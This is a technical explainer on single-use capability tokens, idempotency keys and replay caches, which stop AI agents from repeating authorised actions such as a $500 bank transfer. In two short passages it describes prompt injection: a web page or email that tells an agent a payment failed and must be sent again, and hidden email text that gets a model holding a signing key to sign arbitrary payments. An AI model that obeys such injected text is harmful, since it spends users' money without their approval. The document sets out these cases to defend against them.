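# Single-use capability tokens and the prevention of repeated AI agent actions

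## How one authorised action can happen twice

A single-use capability token is a protected piece of data that authorises one particular operation, such as a bank transfer of a stated sum to a stated account. The receiving software must accept the token at most once. Researchers have proposed such tokens for AI agents because an agent with permission to do something once can end up doing it twice. This often happens because a reply goes missing or a program restarts, and the software tries again, as its programmers intended. Refusing a used token stops only some of these repetitions, so the system also needs durable records of what the user approved and protection against duplicates at the service that carries out the action.

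### Agents, tools and effects

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model inside a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop for Codex, the company's coding agent. The loop starts with a user's request. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with given arguments on an outside service. The result of the call is added to the model's input, and the loop repeats. The ordinary software that runs the loop is the harness, and the service that carries out a call is the tool server.

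An authorised action can happen twice because the model produces the same call again, or because the harness re-sends a failed call without involving the model. Vishnuvardhan Reddy Kaithapuram, who builds agents at Amazon Advertising, adds a third cause in Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026). The message queues between programs deliver each message at least once, so they sometimes deliver it twice even when nothing has failed.

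The harm from repeating an operation depends on what the operation does. Reading an account balance twice takes a little extra time, while paying a bill twice costs the amount of the bill. Some operations that change things are still safe to repeat, such as setting a daily spending limit to $500. Engineers call these operations idempotent, meaning that doing them several times has the same effect as doing them once. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, bases its retry rules on whether a request is safe to repeat. After a network timeout, the caller retries a read-only query, but if a submission may already have taken effect, the caller must first check what happened to the original request.

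A harness cannot always tell which sort of operation it is handling. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label their tools as read-only, destructive or idempotent. By default, it cautiously treats a tool as destructive and as neither read-only nor idempotent. But the labels are only hints, so a wrong one can make a payment look like a harmless query.

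### A transfer of $500

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give a small example that contains most of the difficulty. A user approves one transfer of $500. The bank carries it out, and the acknowledgement never arrives. With the parts filled in, the sequence runs like this:

1. The harness displays the amount and the recipient, and the user approves. This single authenticated decision is the confirmation event.
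2. The issuer, the program that creates tokens, gives the harness a single-use token, z1.
3. The harness sends the bank's tool server a transfer call with z1 attached.
4. The tool server checks z1, marks it as used and moves $500.
5. The tool server sends an acknowledgement, and the network loses it.
6. The harness reaches its time limit and passes the model a message that the call timed out.
7. The model produces a second call for the same transfer. The issuer finds that the user approved this action and creates a fresh token, z2.
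8. The tool server checks z2, finds it unused and moves another $500.

Every component followed its own rules, and the tool server accepted each token once, but the user has paid $1,000 on one approval. This happened because the issuer tracked the tokens and not the approval behind them. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested proposed an equivalent call again, as in step 7, after 39.8 per cent of uncertain outcomes.

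### Why a timeout settles nothing

At step 6, the harness can detect only that no answer came in time. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three possible explanations: the call may have failed before it ran, it may still be running, or it may have finished without the result being visible yet. Sending the call again completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two.

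Querying the bank does not always show which of these histories occurred. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls two outcomes observation-equivalent when the caller gets the same response with the same probability in both, and when every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same answer. A transfer that never ran and one still on its way are equivalent in this sense, because the account shows nothing in either case. An error message may be no more informative than a missing reply, since Li's test services sometimes return a general server error (HTTP 500) after the write has gone through. A specific refusal, such as one for a malformed account number, is better evidence that nothing happened, and *OpenAgenet* treats it separately from a missing reply.

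The problem is much older than AI agents. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a system at Xerox that let a program on one computer call a procedure on another almost as if it were local. If the call returned, the system guaranteed that the procedure had run exactly once. If the caller got an error instead, the procedure had run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

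Their system could resend a call packet as often as necessary without running the procedure twice. Each call carried an identifier made up of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number. The receiving machine kept the latest sequence number from each process and discarded any call packet whose number was not higher. But if a program received an error and made the call again, the new call would get a new sequence number, and the receiving machine would run it as new work.

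Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that only the application can suppress duplicates it creates itself, because they look like different messages to the network. Similarly, the network can confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender needs confirmation that the receiving application acted on it, and only that application can provide this. In the $500 example, this confirmation is the message that went missing.

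Birrell and Nelson also set no time limit on a call, so the caller kept waiting as long as the other machine answered its periodic probes. If a harness gives up after thirty seconds, however, even a slow response from the bank leaves it unclear whether the action happened.

Engineers describe such systems by how many times an operation may run. Spector (1982), in *Performing Remote Operations Efficiently on a Local Computer Network*, worked this out for each kind of failure:

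| Spector's class | No failure | Lost messages | Lost messages and a crash of the receiving machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| At-least-once | 1 | 1 or more | 0 or more |
| Only-once, type 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Only-once, type 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The usual modern terms are at-most-once, at-least-once and exactly-once. A caller that never re-sends gets at-most-once behaviour and sometimes leaves the bill unpaid, while one that re-sends until it hears back gets at-least-once behaviour and sometimes pays twice. Exactly-once corresponds to the bottom row. It takes more work to provide because the receiving process has to restart in a known state after a crash, using storage that survives the crash.

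Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014) describes a simpler way to get much the same result. The system guarantees only at-least-once calls and relies on the procedures themselves being idempotent, so a request may run several times but take effect only once. This exactly-once effect is the realistic aim for the $500 transfer, because nobody can guarantee that the request will cross the network only once.

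### Tokens that expire with use, and keys meant for reuse

Capabilities come from the security of early shared computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object named on it. Permission comes from holding the ticket, whereas an identity-based system would look the presenter up in a list. A capability token is such a ticket stored as data. The definition doesn't limit how often the holder can present it, and presenting it doesn't change the data. To make a token single-use, a program has to keep a durable record that the token has been used.

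The program must also check for the note and write it in one atomic update, a step that completes as a whole or not at all and that no other request can interrupt. If the tool server instead looks up z1, finds it unused, and marks it a moment later, a second call carrying z1 that arrives in between will also find it unused.

A retry is a caller's further attempt at an operation after getting no satisfactory answer. A replay is the presentation of a message or permission that has already been used. They differ in purpose but can involve identical messages. If the harness re-sends z1 after the acknowledgement is lost, it is retrying, but the tool server receives the same bytes that a thief with a copy of z1 would send.

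A single-use token is a poor tool for recovery. The tool server must refuse token z1 the second time. This protects the user's money, but the harness can't tell from the refusal whether the transfer went through, because the server might have marked the token as used and then crashed before moving any money.

An idempotency key, by contrast, identifies one operation, and the harness is supposed to send it again with every retry. The tool server performs the transfer when the key first arrives, stores the result, and returns the stored result whenever the same key comes back, so the harness gets the receipt it missed. For services that support keys, Li's recovery rule is to re-issue the request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives. Kaithapuram warns that a random key created for each attempt is useless, since every retry then looks like a new request.

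An idempotency key does not grant permission. Any caller can make one up, and the server treats a new key as a new transfer. A sound design therefore needs both keys and single-use tokens. But if the server rejects used tokens before checking keys, it will also reject the retries that the keys are meant to make safe.

*Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) describes a refund whose acknowledgement is lost. Before a replacement program takes over the task, the person who started it loses permission to make refunds. The program may still need to check whether the first refund went through and close the matter, but it has no authority to send another. Evidence about an earlier attempt is separate from permission for a new one, so a system that stores both as one "retry" flag will get one of them wrong.

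### Seven ways to exceed one approval

Xu and colleagues, whose control system is called CapLease, list seven failures that a use limit must withstand. All seven can start from the $500 approval, and all can happen without malicious intent.

| Failure | What happens | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Old token presented again | z1 arrives after the server has marked it as used | The harness re-sends the call unchanged |
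| Fresh token issued | The issuer creates z2 for the approval behind z1 | The model proposes the transfer again |
| Concurrent issuance | Two simultaneous requests each create a record for one approval | Two worker programs share a task |
| Concurrent admission | Two calls pass the check before either marks the permission as used | A queue delivers one call to two workers |
| Use by another party | A program presents a token bound to a different one | An agent hands its token to a helper agent |
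| Confirmation replayed | One click on "approve" backs two separate authorisations | A browser re-sends the click and the server gives it a new identifier |
| Repetition after a crash | A program stops after the money moves but before it saves the result, then starts the step again | Any crash at that moment |

Refusing used tokens prevents only the failure in the first row. The second, third and sixth rows are easy to confuse because all three end with more permission than the user gave, but they fail at different points. With a fresh token, the issuer hands out a second token for an approval it has already served. In concurrent issuance, two requests race and neither finds the other's record in time. In a confirmation replay, the system makes an earlier error by counting one human decision as two, and every later step may work correctly.

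None of the seven strictly needs an adversary, though use by another party comes closest, because it normally means theft and can otherwise happen only through a careless hand-over. It also differs from the other six in that only one transfer takes place, but at the wrong program's request. A thief who presents z1 first uses up the only permission, and the server then refuses the rightful harness. To prevent this, the server must check who is presenting the token as well as whether it is fresh.

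An attacker can also deliberately cause repeated actions that look accidental. The threat model of Xu and colleagues includes an attacker who controls a web page or email that the agent reads. A sentence there saying that the payment failed and must be sent again could be enough to trigger a second call, without the attacker stealing or forging anything. To the issuer, the resulting request would look the same as a legitimate retry.

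### Three counts

To say precisely what has gone wrong, Xu and colleagues count three things for each approval: the uses issued, the calls admitted for execution, and the effects caused in the outside world. If the user approved *b* uses, none of the three may exceed *b*. For the $500 transfer *b* is 1. The counts can come apart:

| Course of events | Uses issued | Calls admitted | Effects caused |
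|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply, then a fresh token z2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One token, two calls pass the check together | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One token, one admitted call, then a crash and a re-sent request | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each count requires a separate control. To limit uses issued, the issuer keeps one durable authorisation record for each combination of action and confirmation event, and returns that record when a second request arrives. An atomic update at admission limits the calls admitted. Neither control prevents the duplicate payment in the last row, where the issuer and the admission check both stayed within the limit. Only the tool server can prevent this, by recognising the idempotency key on the re-sent request and returning the first result.

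## What a single-use token contains

A single-use token has to describe an action before anyone can limit how often it happens. If z1 stated only that the agent may make one payment, an agent misled by a malicious email could pay the wrong recipient, and the tool server would have no grounds for refusing. Most of the token therefore specifies the $500 transfer, and only the unique identifier is there to prevent repetition.

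### The fields of z1

The fields of z1 in the table below come from two proposals for AI agents, *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) and *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026). Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

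| Field | Value in z1 | Misuse it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The bank's authorisation service | An attacker issues tokens from a service of their own |
| Holder | The harness's public key | A thief presents a copy of z1 |
| Tool | The transfer operation | The agent spends the approval on another operation, such as closing the account |
| Digest of the arguments | A fingerprint of the amount, currency and payee | The agent changes $500 to $5,000, or changes the payee |
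| Target | The user's current account | The money leaves the user's savings instead |
| Audience | The bank's payment server | Someone presents z1 to another server that trusts the same issuer |
| Expiry | One minute after issue | Someone finds z1 in an old log and tries it |
| Unique identifier | A long random string | Anyone presents z1 a second time |
| Signature or authentication code | Computed over all the other fields | Anyone edits a field |

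The digest is the output of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Coetzee computes it over a small record, called the intent, that holds the tool, its parameters and the target:

`digest = base64url( SHA-256( "spt-txn-intent-v1" || 0x00 || JCS(intent) ) )`

The fixed label at the front keeps this digest from matching a hash computed elsewhere in the system for another purpose. JCS is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which rewrites structured data in one standard form. Without it, two programs could write the same transfer with the amount and currency in different orders, get different digests, and reject a valid call.

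The opposite mistake, in which two programs read different values from the same record, is more dangerous. Suppose a record lists the amount twice, first as $5 and then as $500. One program might show the user the first value while another pays the second. Coetzee requires software to reject such records and to write sums of money as text so that no program rounds them. He also wants the issuer and the verifier to share a single implementation of these rules. He lists a mismatch between the two first among the likely risks because it bypasses authorisation completely.

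Niyikiza's token allows looser limits on arguments. It lists the permitted tools and limits each argument to an exact value, a range or a pattern. This suits an agent that needs to read any file in one folder. For a transfer, the issuer would use an exact value for every argument. Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, the verifier must refuse arguments that the token does not mention, so an agent could not add one that makes the payment monthly.

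The last field is either a message authentication code or a digital signature, depending on who needs to check the token. A message authentication code is a checksum that requires a secret key, and the same key both creates and checks it. This works if the bank issues and verifies its own tokens. If other companies must verify them, each would need the key and could then issue tokens itself. A digital signature avoids this problem because the issuer signs with a private key and everyone else checks with a public one.

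None of these fields identifies the user's decision. Coetzee's tokens carry a "human anchor", a disguised reference to the person who authorised the first token in a chain, but it is the same in every token from that chain. The fresh token z2 from the earlier example would match z1 except in its identifier and times, and would pass every check that z1 passed.

### Why the model must not issue tokens

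A model's output depends on everything in its input, including web pages and emails that strangers wrote. If the model held the signing key, an instruction hidden in an email could cause it to sign a valid token for any payment. The key would also be hard to keep secret, since text in a model's input can reappear in its output.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) states the usual design rule that the language model proposes an action and ordinary deterministic software decides what happens to it. The model can fill in the payee and the amount, but a separate program puts them into standard form, computes the digest and signs the token after the user approves.

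That program should also sit outside the harness. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) treats every component that the model's output can steer as untrusted, including the software that schedules and sends tool calls and any memory the agent can read. This includes the harness in the $500 example, which may carry z1 but should not be able to create z2.

The approval prompt on the user's screen needs the same protection. If the model writes the prompt ("Pay the electricity bill?"), the user may approve one thing while the program signs another. Yu and colleagues require a trusted program on the user's side to generate the prompt from exactly the data that the signature covers. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a web browser. Before such an agent submits a form, the digest must cover the values actually in the form, which may differ from what the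 model reported typing.

### Checking the token

Drawing on these proposals, a tool server could check z1 in this order:

1. Reject the token if it is too large, then look up the issuer's key and verify the signature.
2. Check that the token has not expired and that its issue time is not in the future.
3. Check that the audience is this server.
4. Check that nobody has revoked the token, if the system supports revocation.
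5. Check that the presenter controls the holder's private key.
6. Put the arguments of the actual call into standard form, compute the digest, and compare it, the tool and the target with the token.
7. Mark the identifier as used in one atomic step, and refuse the call if it was already marked.
8. Carry out the transfer.

The server checks the signature first because it can't trust the other fields until it knows who wrote them. Niyikiza also wants it checked early so that an attacker can't crash the server with a malformed token. The server should take the signature algorithm from its own records of the issuer. If it trusted the algorithm named in the token, an attacker could name a weak one, or none at all.

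Step 7 comes late so that a faulty request doesn't use up the approval. If the server marked z1 as used before checking the arguments, anyone with a copy could make it unusable by sending it with the wrong amount. Yu and colleagues use the opposite order in their system, where a random value makes each approval fresh. Their software uses up that value as soon as an approval arrives, even if a later check fails, so nobody gets a second attempt with it. The drawback is that a garbled approval forces the user to approve again.

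Step 7 is also the easiest to leave out. Niyikiza and Coetzee each publish an eight-step verification procedure, and neither procedure includes recording that a token has been used. Niyikiza separately requires a record of used identifiers for payments, deletions and other irreversible calls, but leaves the choice of storage to the implementer. Coetzee mentions single-use enforcement in one clause of his security section. An engineer who implemented only the numbered steps could build a server that accepts the same payment request twice.

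### Proof of possession and attenuation

OAuth, the standard that lets an app act on a user's account without the user's password, normally uses bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. Agents make this riskier because, as Niyikiza points out, their tokens can pass through the model's input, the results of tool calls and messages between agents, where other components can read them.

Proof of possession makes a stolen copy of a token useless by itself. The IETF standardised one form for OAuth, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), as RFC 9449 in 2023. The client creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the access token. With every request, the client signs a short proof containing the request's method and web address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving server checks that the signing key matches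 the fingerprint. A thief who copied the token but not the private key can't produce a new proof.

A DPoP proof does not cover the request body, so it doesn't fix the amount of a transfer. Niyikiza's version adds the tool and its arguments to the signed proof. He recommends accepting a proof whose timestamp is within 30 seconds of the server's clock, which leaves about a minute in which someone could resend a captured proof. He allows this for harmless reads but forbids it for calls with side effects, where the server must remember every proof it has accepted.

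Even if the server kept a permanent record of every proof, the token wouldn't be single-use. After the lost acknowledgement, the harness still has the token and the private key. It can sign a second proof for the same $500 transfer, with a new random identifier, and the server will find no record of it. The token then permits two payments, even though the server accepts each proof only once. Niyikiza acknowledges that his tokens do not limit how many times an agent can make a permitted call. To make the token single-use, the server must record the token's own identifier.

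Attenuation solves a different problem, which is how to pass on less authority than one has. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of authentication codes. The issuer starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and each new restriction, or caveat, uses the previous code as its key:

`s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)`
`s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee is Northside Electric")`
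`s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount is at most $500")`

An agent that receives s2 can add a third caveat without contacting the issuer. It can't remove the second, because that would require s1, which can't be computed from s2. The verifier starts from K, recomputes the chain and checks that the request meets every caveat. Every verifier of a macaroon therefore holds the key for making new ones, a fair objection raised in *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another Internet-Draft. Niyikiza's tokens replace the shared secret with signatures, and each new token includes a hash of its parent, so an agent can't move it under a different grant.

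The calculation that verifies a token gives the same answer every time, so the server can enforce a "valid once" caveat only by keeping a record of which tokens have been used. Attenuation, which lets the holder of a token derive narrower ones, can make repetition easier. The holder can create a hundred tokens for the same transfer, each with a new identifier, and use each one once. Niyikiza's format lets the issuer forbid this by setting the maximum delegation depth to zero, which seems right for a one-off payment.

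Neil (2026), replying to Niyikiza on the OAuth mailing list, noted that a parent token stays valid after another token is derived from it, and asked what stops the last agent in a chain from sending the parent back to an earlier agent. A tool server would refuse the parent token alone, because the last agent lacks the matching private key. Neil was concerned about messages between agents, where that check may not happen.

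### One-shot capabilities in operating systems

Operating systems had single-use capabilities long before anyone proposed them for agents. In KeyKOS, a commercial system of the 1980s, a program that called another program stopped and waited for the answer. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gave the called program a resume key, which it could use to send the answer and restart the caller. The called program could copy the key or pass it on, but using any copy made all of them stop working. The caller therefore received at most one answer to each call.

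EROS, a 1990s successor to KeyKOS, used a counter to make resume keys single-use. Each waiting process had a call count, and a resume key contained the count at the time of the call. When a program used the key, the kernel increased the process's count. Any remaining copies still contained the old count, so they stopped working without the kernel having to find them.

seL4, a later kernel whose developers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification, originally took a stricter line. It placed a reply capability in a reserved slot belonging to the program that received the call. The program could move the capability but not copy it, and the kernel deleted it on use.

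These designs are simpler than anything available to the bank because programs held only references to their capabilities. The capabilities themselves were entries in memory that only the kernel could change, and every use went through the kernel. A token sent over a network is a string of bytes, and the bank can't find or delete the copies in logs and backups. It can do roughly what EROS did and change its own record so that every copy fails, but this is much harder when several servers accept the same token.

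The older systems also had the limitation that z2 exposes. A resume key limited the answers to one call, but a program that called again got a new key.

### SUDP: using a secret without holding it

Many services accept an API key instead of a token as specific as z1. An API key is a password for programs that works until someone cancels it. An agent with the bank's API key could make the $500 transfer any number of times. API keys also leak, and Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 add-on skills for agents that found credential leaks in 520.

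Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) keeps the key away from the agent altogether. It has three roles. The requester is the agent, and the authoriser is normally the user, with a phone or security key. A separate service, the custodian, stores the API key in encrypted form and makes the call to the bank. For the transfer, the protocol works like this:

1. Propose. The agent makes its usual call, with a meaningless reference in place of the API key. The custodian turns the call into a standard description *o*, which states the action, who may carry it out, when permission ends and how many times the action may run. It adds a fresh random value *r* and sends both to the user's device.
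2. Authorise. The device displays *o*. If the user approves, a passkey (a login credential whose private key never leaves the device) signs a hash of *r* and *o*. The same step produces a wrapping key, which the custodian needs to unlock its encrypted store. The device sends the signature and the wrapping key to the custodian.
3. Redeem. The custodian strikes *r* off its list of unused values, checks the expiry and the signature, unlocks the API key and makes the transfer. It returns only the bank's result to the agent.

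The value that the passkey signs is

`β = H( label || r || H(o) )`

where H is a hash function. If anyone changes the payee after the user approves, the custodian computes a different β and the signature no longer matches.

The same user action approves a request and lets the custodian open its own store, which the custodian can't do alone because it doesn't keep the wrapping key. A hijacked agent can propose a transfer to a criminal but can't make the transfer itself. If the user approves that transfer, SUDP will carry it out.

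Yu and colleagues define seven properties that a system of this kind should have:

| Property | Meaning | Met by SUDP itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation verifiability | Every execution traces back to an approval by the user | Yes |
| Operation binding | The approval covers one specific operation | Yes |
| Use boundedness | Executions stay within the limits the user approved | Yes |
| Confidentiality if the agent is compromised | An attacker who controls the agent can't get the secret | Yes |
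| Confidentiality if storage is breached | An attacker who reads the custodian's disk can't get the secret | Yes |
| Confidentiality if memory is breached | An attacker who reads the custodian's memory during a call can't get the secret | No, it needs special hardware |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period is no help in another | Yes, if the service replaces and cancels old secrets |

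SUDP's designers compared it with ten other designs and rated only SUDP as fully meeting use boundedness. They rated two others as partly meeting it. They also chose the criteria, so the comparison mostly shows that other designers were working on different problems.

Use boundedness is the most important property here. Its proof assumes that the custodian uses up each *r* exactly once and that nobody tampers with the custodian's records while an approval is valid. These assumptions are reasonable for a single well-run server, but they cover the part of the system that is hardest to build. The paper leaves computer-checked proofs of the protocol to future work.

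SUDP is also not always single-use. The user can sign an approval that allows one execution, as for a transfer, or unlimited executions until the expiry date, as for reading an inbox. The limit applies to each approval separately, so if the bank's reply is lost and the agent proposes the transfer again, a second approval allows another execution.

The protocol adds little computing time. Over 100 runs between programs on one machine, an ordinary call with an API key took an average of 0.45 milliseconds, and a call through SUDP took 1.21. The test used a passkey simulated in software and left out the time a person needs to read the request and respond. That delay will be thousands of times longer, and the paper lists the burden of asking users for approval as an open question.

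### The drafts before the IETF

Niyikiza, Coetzee and Das have each submitted a design to the IETF as an individual Internet-Draft, and the IETF has not adopted any of them. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and details change between versions. Coetzee, for example, confused a guide to OAuth security with a different specification in the previous version and corrected the mistake in the current one.

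| | Attenuating tokens (Niyikiza) | SPT-Txn (Coetzee) | Tool-use binding (Das) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 01, 15 June 2026 | 03, July 2026 | 03, 5 September 2026 |
| Lapses | 17 December 2026 | 20 January 2027 | 9 March 2027 |
| Intended status | Standard | Experimental | Informational |
| What one token permits | Calls to listed tools within set limits | One declared action | One call with exact arguments |
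| Passing authority on | Holder can derive narrower tokens | Narrowing chain that ends in one transaction token | Each call needs its own authority |
| Is the token single-use? | No, although the server must remember proofs for risky calls | Yes, but only the security section requires it | Yes, as part of the main procedure |
| Where the check happens | At the point that receives the call | At the point that receives the call | In the harness, just before it sends the call |

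Das's design comes closest to the single-use token this field needs. Most harnesses execute a model's tool request as soon as it arrives. Das would have them first pass it to a function called `enforce()`, which recomputes the digest, looks up the permission, checks that it is unexpired and meant for this destination, and marks the permission as used before allowing the call. If the result of any step is late or uncertain, the function blocks the call.

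Under Das's rules for retries, a harness that has already used the permission may fetch the original result or start again with a new action, but it must never send the old call again. One test in his previous version stops the program after it marks the permission as used but before it makes the call. When the program restarts, it must not make the call. This prevents a double payment, but in that case the bill goes unpaid.

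Das published working code that passes all ten of its tests. Over 500 runs, the whole check took a median of 65 microseconds, and 99 per cent of runs took less than 177 microseconds. He stresses that these timings come from one machine with a local database and a dummy tool, and exclude network time.

If the check happens in the harness, the bank doesn't have to change anything, but any program with the bank's credentials can bypass the check. Das therefore recommends moving the credentials into a separate process that performs the check. He has also published an international patent application on the broader architecture behind the design, which is relevant to any company considering adopting it.

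SPT-Txn is easily confused with *Txn-Tokens* (2026), a separate draft from the IETF's own OAuth group. Those tokens carry one transaction's details between the internal services that handle it. Several services receive the same token by design, so a token can belong to one transaction without being single-use. Some consolidation looks likely, since *Agent Delegation Chain* aims to converge with both Niyikiza's format and SPT-Txn.

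### Tokens in agent payments

Companies have taken these ideas furthest into commercial use in agent payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is built around mandates, which are signed records of what a user agreed to buy. When the user is present, the merchant signs the contents of the shopping cart and the user then signs the purchase on their own device, creating a cart mandate. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, they sign an intent mandate, which describes the goods and sets an expiry date.

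In AP2's first version, the merchant's signature on a cart covers many of the same things as z1: an issuer, an audience, an expiry a few minutes away, a unique identifier and a hash of the cart. The identifier is meant to prevent replay, but this only works if the mandate's recipient, which could be the merchant's payment processor or the company that holds the user's card details, keeps a record of used identifiers. The mandate also serves as evidence. If the user is charged twice for one cart, both charges point to the same signed document, which should help settle the dispute.

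An intent mandate gives much weaker protection against repeated purchases. In the first version, it had no field for the number of purchases, so an agent told to buy concert tickets could put together two carts that both fit the description. A check for replayed carts would accept both because each cart would have its own identifier.

Stripe, a payments company, launched shared payment tokens in the same month, alongside purchases inside ChatGPT. The software that runs the agent requests a token from Stripe based on the buyer's saved card. The token names one seller and sets a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The agent passes the token to the seller, who sends it to Stripe with the payment request. Stripe checks the limits and charges the card. The seller never receives the card number, and anyone who stole the token would have to charge the card through that seller's Stripe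 account.

Stripe announced limits on the amount and the time, but not on the number of uses. The limit on uses appears in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published together. Its first version described each delegated payment as "one-time" and linked it to a particular checkout session. The payment company enforces this, and Stripe is well placed to do so because a seller can't charge the card without going through a record that Stripe keeps. The shared payment token is only a reference to that record, much as a program's capability was a reference to an entry in the kernel's memory. Some blockchain payments get a similar effect from a number in the signed payment, which the shared ledger marks as used.

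Limiting each token to one use works well against a seller who submits the same token twice. It is less effective when an agent opens a new checkout session for the same item, because the agent can obtain a second one-time token and the payment company will accept both.

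## Recording that a token has been used

The signature on z1 stays valid after the transfer, so the tool server needs a store of used tokens, such as a database, that every copy of its software checks before acting. Keeping only one copy of the store is simplest, because several copies can have different records of which tokens have been used.

### The gap between checking and marking

If the server looks up z1 and marks it in two separate steps, a second request can slip in between them. Suppose a queue delivers the harness's call to two worker programs, A and B:

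| Moment | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up z1 and finds no entry | |
| 2 | | Looks up z1 and finds no entry |
| 3 | Writes "z1 used" | |
| 4 | | Writes "z1 used" |
| 5 | Transfers $500 | Transfers $500 |

Putting the lookup and the write inside a database transaction may not help. At the "read committed" setting, the default in several popular databases, a transaction cannot read changes that other transactions have not yet committed, so both lookups can still return nothing. Fernandez (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *Agent Control Protocol*, a specification for approving agents' actions before they run. The design is safe only at the stricter "serializable" setting, where simultaneous transactions behave as if they had run one after another.

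A simpler repair is to make the check and the write a single operation:

```sql
CREATE TABLE used_tokens (
  issuer text, token_id text, attempt_id text, keep_until timestamp,
  PRIMARY KEY (issuer, token_id)
);

INSERT INTO used_tokens
VALUES (:issuer, :token_id, :attempt_id, :keep_until)
ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
```

The primary key prevents two rows from having the same issuer and identifier. After the insert, the database reports how many rows it added. The worker that gets 1 makes the transfer, and the worker that gets 0 refuses it. If B's insert arrives while A's is still in progress, the database makes B wait for A's outcome.

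Alternatively, the issuer can write a row when it creates the token, and the tool server then changes that row:

```sql
UPDATE tokens SET state = 'PREPARED', attempt_id = :attempt_id
WHERE token_id = :token_id AND state = 'ISSUED';
```

A compare-and-swap changes a value only if it still holds the value the program expected. The CapLease prototype uses conditional updates of this kind. Xu and colleagues tested CapLease with eight simultaneous consumers for each of 282 high-risk actions, and it prevented duplicate admissions.

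If a row goes missing, a used token looks new again in the first design, while in the second the token stops working. The second failure is safer, but that design requires the issuer and the tool server to share a store, and the issuer must write a row even for tokens that nobody ever presents.

The `attempt_id` column is there because the database's reply to an insert can get lost. The worker then can't tell whether the insert succeeded, just as the harness can't tell whether its request succeeded after a timeout. The worker can repeat the insert with the same attempt identifier and then read the row. If the row contains that identifier, the worker's insert succeeded and it may go ahead. Otherwise, another request inserted the row first.

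### How long to remember

A table of used tokens is called a replay cache. The server can delete a token's entry once it would refuse the token for being too old. This is slightly after the expiry time, because servers usually allow some tolerance for differences between machines' clocks. If the server deleted entries at the expiry time, it would accept used tokens again until the tolerance ran out.

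Suppose a server receives 2,000 tokens a second, each valid for 300 seconds, and allows 60 seconds of tolerance. The cache must hold:

`2,000 × (300 + 60) = 720,000 entries`
`720,000 × 64 bytes ≈ 46 MB`

A 64-byte entry has room for a 32-byte hash of the issuer and identifier, a time, and some indexing. A general-purpose database may need several times as much space, which is still not a lot. If the server also accepts tokens dated up to 60 seconds ahead of its own clock, a token can stay acceptable for 420 seconds after its first use, and the cache could reach 840,000 entries, or 54 MB. Long-lived tokens are more of a problem, since tokens valid for a day would need about 11 GB at the same rate.

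Speed is more likely to be the limit than size. On a laptop, Fernandez's approval software handled about 376,000 requests a second when it kept the records in its own memory, and about 2,300 when it used a separate database that it had to contact seven or eight times per request. Grouping those messages into two exchanges raised the figure to 4,200. A conditional insert needs only one exchange, but for the record to survive a crash, the database must also save it to disk before replying.

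Clock errors can allow a token to be reused, however large the cache is. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) describes a prototype that checks signed records and tokens before an agent can act on them. It was supposed to reject records more than 300 seconds old, but it accepted one dated 600 seconds in the future because the record's age was negative and so less than 300. Only someone with a signing key could have created such a record, and Leong fixed the flaw by rejecting anything dated more than five seconds ahead. Before the fix, a cache that deleted every entry 300 seconds after use would have deleted this record's entry ten minutes before the record became too old to accept. The server should therefore calculate `keep_until` from the token's own expiry time, not from the time of use.

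A clock that jumps backwards causes a similar failure. If the server deletes old entries and an administrator then sets the server's clock back five minutes, some expired tokens become valid again and the server has no record of them. To prevent this, the server can save the latest `keep_until` time among the entries it has deleted and refuse any token whose `keep_until` time is the same or earlier.

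### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter takes much less memory than a table, but it can wrongly show an unused token as used. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To record a token, the server runs the token's identifier through several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a token, the server hashes its identifier the same way and looks at the resulting positions. If any of those bits is 0, the server has never recorded the token. If all of them are 1, it probably has, although recording other tokens may have set the same bits.

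The filter therefore detects every used token, but it sometimes reports a new token as used. For an error rate of *p*, it needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/*p*) bits per token. With one error in a million, that is 29 bits, so the 720,000 tokens above would take 2.6 MB instead of 46 MB. At 2,000 tokens a second, the server would still refuse a valid token about every eight minutes. The server also can't remove one token without disturbing others that share its bits. A common solution is to keep two filters and clear the older one periodically, which doubles the memory.

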